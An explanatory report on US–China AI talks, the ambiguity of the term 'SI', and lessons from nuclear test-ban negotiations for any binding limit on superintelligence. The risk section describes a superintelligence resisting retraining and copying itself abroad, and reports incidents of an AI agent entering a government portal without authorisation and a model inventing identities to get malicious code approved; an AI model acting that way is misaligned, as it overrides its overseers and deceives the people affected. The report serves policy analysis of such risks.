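# US–China scientific dialogue on AI risk: can government-authorised talks produce binding limits on superintelligence?

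## What a binding limit on superintelligence would be

In September 2026 the governments of the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on artificial intelligence and agreed to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Scientists from the two countries had already been discussing the dangers of advanced AI among themselves for years. Some of them want the talks to produce a binding limit on superintelligence. Such a limit would restrict the development of AI far beyond human ability, and each state would have accepted it as an obligation under international law. No such limit exists. Some people who follow the question think the talks could produce one, while others expect modest safeguards at most. A third group thinks the talks do harm, for instance by slowing one side while the other carries on.

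### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text or code in an enormous collection, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of errors. They then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, a person or another program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The first stage supplies most of a model's knowledge. The second has done much to turn models into agents, which carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision.

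All of this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁶ operations. A leading chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need about three thousand years, while a developer with 50,000 chips needs weeks or months. People who want to limit AI focus on compute because a warehouse of chips with its own power lines is harder to hide than an idea or a file of code.

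The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights closed, so customers use the model over the internet and the company can change or withdraw it. Chinese developers more often publish theirs. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and no government can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

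As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail them by some months. Leading models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full day or longer. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Their abilities are uneven, and a model that can prove a new theorem may still misread a simple picture.

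### Two meanings of one word

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which no system yet does. Even the best chess program does not qualify, and neither does a model that only matches good scientists. Guy Zidkia, a company founder interviewed in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), defines it similarly, as intelligence that surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field".

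The US government now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind, which is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had been promoting the name for some days, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already pointed out that it was an existing term of art. The order kept the definition of AI already in US law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that people give it, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so it includes spam filters. Trump's earlier AI order, in the Federal Register (2025), relied on the same section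 of the US Code to define "AI".

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Giella, writing after that deadline, still cites the old definition. Other American politicians have refused the new usage. California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it, which is roughly the researchers' sense. Spelling helps a little in telling the two senses apart, since the industry usually writes one word and the administration writes two capitalised words. But Giella's headline uses the single word for the administration's term.

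The double meaning of "SI" can make a diplomatic agreement look much larger than it is. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a White House fact sheet on Xi Jinping's September visit, announced a US–China SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". In the researchers' sense of "SI", this means the two powers have begun talks about machines that could outthink humanity, perhaps with a view to restraining them, whereas in the statute's sense they have agreed to discuss software in general, from translation apps to weapons. The Chinese text supports the statutory reading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) printed the two governments' wordings together, and the State Council's is almost identical except that it has "AI" wherever the American version has "SI". Xinhua's *China, U.S.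 agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also has "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to adopt the new term, but neither of those Chinese texts uses it.

A similar mistake followed the two leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reported this as an agreement about "superintelligence". Under the statutory definition, the agreement covers the targeting software that armies use now, whereas an agreement about superintelligence would cover nothing that exists. The ambiguity can also make the rivalry look worse than it is. The US government's website, *America's Super Intelligence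 Initiatives*, has the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", but it also lists a programme of SI lessons for schoolchildren, which suggests that it uses the term in the broader statutory sense.

### Why both countries might want a limit

The main argument for a limit is that people could lose control of a superintelligence, meaning they could no longer correct or stop it. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the grader, so developers cannot be sure what aims a model has picked up. While the model is weaker than the people watching it, they can catch its mistakes and retrain it. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have a reason to resist retraining, because retraining would stop it from achieving them, and by definition it would be better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. It could copy itself onto machines in other countries.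 Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote recently that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody holding the process back.

An AI system that escaped human control would endanger both countries, whichever of them had built it. Unlike a missile, it would serve neither government, and the builder's own networks would be the easiest for it to reach. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful, and perhaps even to help it. But this argument holds only for AI that escapes control. If the builder can keep a very capable system obedient, a lead in AI is an ordinary military and economic advantage, and both countries again have a reason to race. The talks are hard in large part because neither government knows which of these cases it faces.

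The failures documented so far are small. ChinaTechNews recounts two from 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In the other, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Both models crossed boundaries that people meant them to stay within, but people could still stop them, so neither case was a full loss of control.

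Some researchers doubt that the danger is real or near. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong approach to human-level intelligence and that engineers can build safe objectives into their successors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of AI forecasts, expect institutions to determine how quickly AI has effects, which would leave more time for ordinary safeguards. Politicians have raised a cruder objection by questioning the motives behind the warnings. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump dismissed the existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while China's leadership and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering to give it to the United States. Both governments have since softened their language.

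### Who talks, and for whom

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official, or track-one, talks, serving officials speak for their governments. The 2026 dialogue is track one. A Chinese spokesperson called it an "inter-governmental dialogue" in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Track-two talks bring together scientists, former officials and other private individuals, who cannot commit their governments to anything. In track 1.5 talks, serving officials join the private experts but attend in a personal capacity. Public events are less formal still, such as the Brookings Institution discussion that China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered in October.

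An official can commit the state, but usually has to clear every sentence beforehand and may know little about how a training run works. A professor or a retired general can propose an idea and drop it the next day, but neither government has to read the report. Officials at a track 1.5 meeting can listen, take an idea back to their government and truthfully deny having agreed to it.

In government-authorised scientific talks, governments appoint the experts and give them a technical question to answer. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1958, when they sent scientists to Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. The question has to be one that expertise can settle, such as whether an inspector could tell how much computing a data centre has done, rather than whether to stop developing AI. Authorisation can give the scientists access to officials and secret information,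 and it means that the governments are waiting for their answer. However, the scientists lose some independence because they are part of a delegation with instructions. The AI passages that the United States and China published in September 2026 do not provide for such a group.

### Four tests and a ladder

Four tests help to tell a real limit from a hopeful communiqué.

A binding limit must apply to something the parties can identify and agree on. Superintelligence itself is a poor choice, because by the time anyone could confirm that a system had reached it, it would be too late to prevent it. Negotiators would have to limit something that comes earlier and is easier to recognise, such as a certain amount of training compute or a particular dangerous capability.

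A binding limit on superintelligence must create an obligation. A document's title matters less than whether the states meant to create a legal duty, and the wording is usually the best evidence of that. For example, "shall not train" expresses a duty, while "will exchange views" restricts nobody. A political commitment falls between the two. It is a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation, though a government that breaks it can still face consequences.

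A binding limit also needs verification, the arms-control term for checking whether a party is keeping its commitment. And it needs a consequence for breach, which could be a penalty, referral to another body or the other side's right to stop complying.

The table lists six possible outcomes of talks, from weakest to strongest, and applies the tests to an example of each. The treaties come from outside AI because the United States and China have no binding rule on AI between them. Both countries are parties to all the conventions in the last two rows.

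| Outcome | Example | Defined object | Obligation | Way to check | Consequence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | None | To meet, at most | None needed | None |
| Shared statement | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, 2023 | Loose: "frontier AI" | None | None | None |
| Incident channel | US–China line for AI incidents, agreed 2026 | "Incident" still undefined | To set up a line | Whether anyone answers | None stated |
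| Political commitment | US–China pledge against commercial cyber-theft, 2015 | Fairly clear | Political only | Each side's own intelligence | Diplomatic cost, possible sanctions |
| Legally binding rule | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Legal | No inspectorate | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Binding rule with verification | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Legal | Declarations and inspections | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN |

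The incident channel is hard to place on the ladder because it limits nothing but, unlike a shared statement, needs staff, equipment and a procedure. The White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and Berkowitz adds that nobody has made clear what each side would tell the other. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the summit's steps were important, since working groups can keep a dispute from escalating.

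The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is a political commitment if both governments publicly stand behind it. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) attributes the understanding to Bessent, and one minister's account does not establish that both governments do. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that American technology executives signed an accord on the day of the renaming order. A headline relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described that accord as "morally binding", but it is not on the ladder because it puts no state under an obligation.

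The Biological Weapons Convention shows how wide the gap between the last two rows can be. The Soviet Union was among the first parties to the convention but ran a huge secret weapons programme for years afterwards, with no inspectors to find it. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way, even if it had a clear object and full legal force.

One rung also does not lead naturally to the next, since a government may want a dialogue precisely because it is only a dialogue. Kratsios welcomed the September agreement but, as Stan reports, warned in the same message that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi was calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

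## A worked example: how scientists' talks led to limits on nuclear tests

The nuclear test ban is the most complete example of governments appointing scientists to prepare a binding limit. The first treaty came five years after the first official conference of experts and did not cover underground tests. A treaty banning all tests took another thirty-three years and is still not in force.

### The question the experts got in 1958

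The talks began privately in July 1957, when twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences became a regular series and a model for later track-two dialogues. Several participants advised their governments, and Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel.

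The governments had their own reasons to talk. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had killed a Japanese fisherman, and protests against testing were growing. But Washington wanted a working control system before any ban, while Moscow wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts study detection, and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the two sides read this differently. The Soviets thought a treaty would follow automatically, whereas the Americans thought the experts would find out whether one was feasible.

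The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to study whether violations of a possible agreement to suspend nuclear tests would be detectable. The covering letters in the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la conférence d'experts* (1958) show that Washington and Moscow had arranged the conference by exchanging diplomatic notes, and that the experts reported to their governments. The question of whether to stop testing was outside the conference's mandate, but Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA's journal, that the Soviet delegation spent the first two days trying to bring it in.

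Tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect because they send out pressure waves and leave radioactive debris, and those in the air also give off a radio pulse. The only detectable sign of a deep underground test is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, America's existing system could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) but could not identify them as nuclear.

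The experts' method for telling explosions from earthquakes was "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves at a station. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The method needs several stations close enough to get a clear signal, so a network needs more stations to detect smaller explosions. To work out how many, the experts had data from one contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

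They considered three networks. The figures below come from Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the standard history of the negotiations.

| Plan | Control posts | Western estimate of what it could identify underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons, 90% at 20 |
| American | About 650 | 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
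| British, which the conference adopted | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, few at 1 kiloton |

The smallest explosion the network had to detect was a political question, because it depended on how much cheating a government could tolerate, and nobody in Washington had settled that. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American chairman, the physicist James Fisk, that the system need not be technically perfect if it made cheating too risky for the Soviets. This principle was sensible but didn't set a threshold. Jacobson and Stein found that the American scientists had no instructions on one. When the British plan was on the table, Fisk tried desperately to learn whether Washington could accept it, but he got no answer, and the delegations agreed on the plan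 anyway.

The Soviets made real concessions to reach agreement. According to Scoville, they long resisted collecting debris by aircraft, which they associated with spying, but eventually accepted flights over national territory in the host country's planes with foreign observers aboard. The conference did not settle who would decide on inspections. Estimates of how many suspicious events the network would leave unexplained ranged from 20 to 100 a year. The West wanted every one of these inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

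### New data and a split by nationality

Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations the day after the conference closed, and they opened on 31 October. By then the United States had finished Hardtack II, a new series of tests in Nevada that included several underground. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the experts had been too optimistic. The first motion of a seismic signal was harder to read than they had assumed, and an explosion of a given size produced a weaker signal than they had expected, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. The agreed network would be reliable down to about 20 kilotons, not 5.

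In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk describes the new data as considerably more reliable than Rainier's. The evidence was still thin, because Richards and Zavales count only two of the explosions as giving signals good enough to judge the system by. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. An American review panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. The Soviets were outraged that a country negotiating a ban was spending money on ways to cheat on it.

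The governments sent their experts back to Geneva in November 1959 to sort this out. The historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, went through the transcripts and found that the scientists' positions matched their nationality without exception. They could not even agree how to convert an explosion's yield into seismic magnitude, the logarithmic scale used for earthquakes. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the two formulas were:

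- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the American formula gives magnitude 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. This gap mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. By the American estimate, monitors would have to distinguish a 1-kiloton test from about 25,000 comparable earthquakes a year worldwide. The Soviets' final figure was 3,000. Much of the difference arose because the Americans averaged in readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, while the Soviets excluded those readings.

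Barth does not think either team deliberately distorted its numbers. The American instructions did not tell the scientists to stress disagreement, and he found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, joined Latter, who opposed one, in defending the cavity theory. There was so little data that scientists could honestly choose the assumptions that suited their side.

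More data eventually settled much of the dispute. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists understood by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero. First motion had turned out to be a poor test. Comparing the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread along its surface works much better, because explosions produce unusually weak surface waves. The Soviet optimism was closer to the truth, but nobody had a method that justified it in 1959, and seismologists worked out the better test too late to help the negotiators.

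### Three inspections or eight

With the science in dispute, the negotiators argued about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events. An inspection team would look for fresh tunnels or testing equipment, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. The Americans based their number on the count of unexplained events. The Soviets regarded every visit as a chance to spy, so they wanted to set the number by political bargaining.

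In February 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30 per cent of the unexplained events, which it took to mean about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. By 1961 the Soviet Union was offering three. The United States lowered its demand to between 12 and 20, and in late 1962 to between eight and ten. The Soviet Union had meanwhile rejected inspections altogether, but then returned to offering two or three.

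The American figures rested on estimates that kept changing. Jacobson and Stein report that the United States had expected 60 to 100 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, its proposed threshold for a ban. New research lowered the estimate to between 10 and 15, so the old demand for 12 to 20 visits would have covered nearly all of them. But by then the United States wanted to ban underground tests of every size, so smaller events counted too, and the estimate rose to between 50 and 75.

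There was also a misunderstanding over the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed that the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev felt that he had made a serious concession and that the Americans had then asked for more.

The same letter also dealt with a proposal from private talks. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would need no foreign staff. Khrushchev took up the idea and treated it as if Washington had accepted it. Kennedy answered that the Americans had signed the proposal as individuals, without consulting responsible officials, and that none of them was a seismologist. The two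 governments still went on to discuss possible sites, but the talks had stopped by the end of January 1963. The Americans thought seven boxes in the Soviet Union might be enough, while the Soviets would accept only three.

Agreement on five inspections and five boxes might not have ended nuclear testing. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have ratified the comprehensive treaty the United States was proposing, even if Moscow had accepted it.

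### A treaty for the tests that were easy to see

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The British and Americans had offered one the previous August. Negotiations began in Moscow on 15 July and lasted ten days. The American delegation brought one seismologist, Frank Press, in case a full ban was still possible, but the Soviets claimed that all their seismologists were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

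The Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963 (MCIS CNS, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2010). It does not mention verification, and it has no control posts or inspectors. Each country would rely on what it could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty was still a binding limit, and radioactive fallout dropped sharply.

The treaty did very little to limit weapons. Kennedy had to promise the US military chiefs an extensive underground testing programme to win their support. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. China refused to sign, tested its first bomb in 1964 and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The parties had banned the tests that they could easily detect and did not need. A similarly weak treaty on superintelligence would be at least as worrying as no treaty,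 because people could mistake it for success.

### Twenty years of preparation

Governments tried expert talks again in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva, at Sweden's suggestion, set up a Group of Scientific Experts. The group, mostly seismologists, was to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Its mandate excluded judging whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban, so the group avoided the question that had caused trouble for Fisk in 1958. It met for twenty years and ran three large trials, in which national stations sent their data to common centres. For most of that time no government was seriously negotiating a comprehensive ban.

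A private project gained more access inside the Soviet Union than the official talks had. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, partly because it said it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American seismologists were installing instruments in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet test site. They set up three stations, the number Kennedy had considered too few. The project was meant to show that Soviet tests could be monitored, but when testing resumed in 1987, the Soviets had the stations switched off during tests, so it never monitored one. It still yielded good data on how seismic waves travel in the region, and it made it hard to keep arguing that Moscow would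 never admit foreign instruments. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official joint experiment.

The nuclear powers agreed in August 1993 to have the Geneva conference negotiate a full ban, a decision that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called crucial. Talks began in January 1994, and the Group of Scientific Experts' work gave the negotiators a tested basis for the monitoring network. The conference needed consensus but did not reach it. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the UN General Assembly instead adopted the text by a vote on 10 September 1996.

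The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many posts as the experts recommended in 1958. It also allows on-site inspections once it is in force. To enter into force, it must be ratified by 44 named states. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified by September 2026. The United States and China have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

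The comprehensive ban has a working monitoring network, but its prohibition is not yet binding as treaty law. States have mostly behaved as if it were, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. That restraint now looks weaker. President Trump ordered a resumption of American testing in October 2025, though none has followed. He also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (both reported in Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The network is also short of money (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

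### Two contrasts: germ weapons and laboratory exchanges

The Biological Weapons Convention is the opposite case, because it is binding but has no inspectors. The secret Soviet bioweapons programme expanded after the convention took effect in 1975 and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Other parties could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. President Boris Yeltsin officially admitted the truth only in 1992.

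Governments then asked experts whether anyone could verify compliance with the convention. In 1992 and 1993 the group reviewed 21 possible measures, from satellite pictures to sampling inside laboratories, and found that none would be enough alone. A tank growing bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one growing them for a weapon, and neither emits anything a foreign station could detect. Negotiators spent six more years on an inspection protocol before the United States rejected it in 2001.

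American and Chinese weapons scientists have also worked together. In the mid-1990s the laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began a programme with their Chinese counterparts on securing and counting nuclear material, and on monitoring a test ban. In 1998 they demonstrated some of the equipment together in Beijing. The following year a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended. Most of the alleged thefts dated from before the programme. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom officials suspected of spying, spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. Prosecutors never showed that he had given China anything, but the exchanges did not resume.

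### What made the talks productive

These cases suggest that productive talks depend on four conditions, though not equally: a narrow technical question, a physical signal to measure, governments that already want a result, and a crisis.

The Group of Scientific Experts kept going for two decades because its question was narrow, and the 1958 conference ran into trouble where its question stopped being technical. But the experts of 1959 had an even more specific question and agreed on almost nothing, and the laboratory exchanges were extremely practical. A narrow question makes it possible for experts to agree, but it does not give governments a reason to accept the answer.

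The physical signal from nuclear tests did more to shape the outcome. The 1963 treaty covers the tests that each side could detect from abroad, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows how much a state can hide when there is nothing to detect. In 1959 the two teams still quarrelled over the same seismograms, but because the tests produced a signal, further measurements could show who had been wrong.

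Governments' willingness to reach an agreement seems to have mattered most. In 1958 the Soviets gave way on aircraft because they wanted an agreed report. In 1963 two leaders who wanted a treaty got one within weeks, without answering the hardest scientific question. But the monitoring experts waited 17 years for a mandate to negotiate. Inferring that governments were willing because they signed would make this argument circular, so what they did before signing is a fairer test. By July 1963 the partial treaty had been on offer for almost a year, and a Senate resolution had backed a ban on atmospheric tests.

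Crisis is the least dependable of the four. Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with pushing both sides towards the 1963 treaty, and Richards and Zavales agree that it made them more flexible. Yet the inspection talks failed three months later. In 1961 Moscow had used the Berlin crisis to justify breaking a three-year pause in testing, with a series of explosions it had clearly been preparing for some time. The 1996 treaty was reached without a crisis, and the crisis over spying in 1999 ended a working exchange.

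Accounts differ on how much credit the scientists deserve. The Nobel committee thought they deserved a good deal, and gave the 1995 peace prize to Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat. Jacobson and Stein give more weight to Kennedy, who took a greater interest than Eisenhower had and was readier to run political risks. They think there might have been no test ban at all without such leadership. In their account, the scientists still played an important supporting role, because Kennedy had to master the technical arguments to cope with his advisers' conflicting advice. The scientists may also deserve some blame. Richards and Zavales argue that the belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a full ban in 1963, and that belief came largely from expert testimony that turned out to be mistaken.

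### What AI has in place of a seismic signal

The closest equivalent to a seismic signal in AI is the physical footprint of a very large data centre, including heat that satellites can detect. This shows that computing is going on, but not what it is for. Training a new model and serving customers with an old one can look alike from outside, much as an underground nuclear test can look like an earthquake. Telling them apart would probably require access to the site or the hardware.

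AI has no equivalent of the fixed relation between an explosion's yield and its seismic magnitude. Rock at a given test site behaves the same way every year, so seismologists could correct their formulas and trust them from then on. But the computing needed to reach a given AI ability keeps falling as methods improve, so a computing threshold that was right when negotiators chose it would go out of date.

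## Opening a channel: what scientists' dialogues have agreed

American and Chinese experts have been meeting regularly to discuss AI since October 2019. They have agreed on some principles, compared terminology and drawn up a list of things that no AI system should be able to do. But they have never agreed on a measurable point at which a developer would have to stop. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review counted a dozen Chinese–Western discussions since 2023. Most left little public record, but three sets of talks left enough to judge them by.

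### Brookings and Tsinghua on military AI

The oldest series brings together the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is about AI in national security, so it has dealt more with weapons than with superintelligence. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, led the first three rounds. According to the South China Morning Post, these covered the targets and data that should be off limits to AI weapons. The series had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

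The teams met in neutral countries with funding from two private foundations. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, lists what they had agreed by then. They agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and attacks whose civilian harm outweighs the military gain. They also agreed that people should keep such weapons under appropriate oversight or control, and that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

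The teams also compiled a glossary, without trying to write common definitions. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they took six terms, such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", and compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that a year later, also in Munich, they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) added those nine in March 2025 and only one more in the following ten months. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, told China Daily that the aim was partly to understand "why we define things differently". The confusion over "SI" in September 2026 shows why this slow work is needed.

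In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts had agreed on this first, which makes it the best candidate for a case of track two changing policy. However, the United States, Britain and France had all made the same commitment in 2022, so only Beijing had to make a new one. The Chinese participants may have made that easier by showing that the wording was harmless, but neither government has published an account of how Beijing decided. The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of CISS, writing in the Tsinghua collection, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

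Five years of private talks did not prepare the governments to talk to each other. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue for Brookings, calls the governments' first official AI meeting, in May 2024, "shambolic" (*From Geneva*, Brookings, 2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. A track-two dialogue ought to catch this kind of mismatch.

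### Company staff in Geneva

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that usually mediates in armed conflicts, convened the meetings. The Financial Times revealed them in January 2024. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of that report, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand.

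The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away. So the Chinese participants, unlike their counterparts, mostly did not build frontier models, and none of them could say much about how a commercial developer would behave. The participants published no agreement. One of them told the Financial Times that international safety standards would be impossible without a deal among "this group of actors", which is plausible, though a participant would want to believe it.

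### Five statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the talks most closely related to superintelligence. Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now organises the series. Each meeting lasts a few days and ends with a statement that the participants sign as individuals.

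The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the resulting statement. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also wanted "clear red lines", and if a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy. The signatories did not say what the lines were or explain how anyone would shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

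They supplied the lines in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and help
- take actions to "unduly" increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
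- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The Beijing signatories also sketched a way to enforce the lines. Each country would register large training runs and adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check the rules, and a country that fell short would lose access to foreign markets. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, so Chinese industry was better represented than it had been in Geneva. The next day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers report on IDAIS's page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name them.

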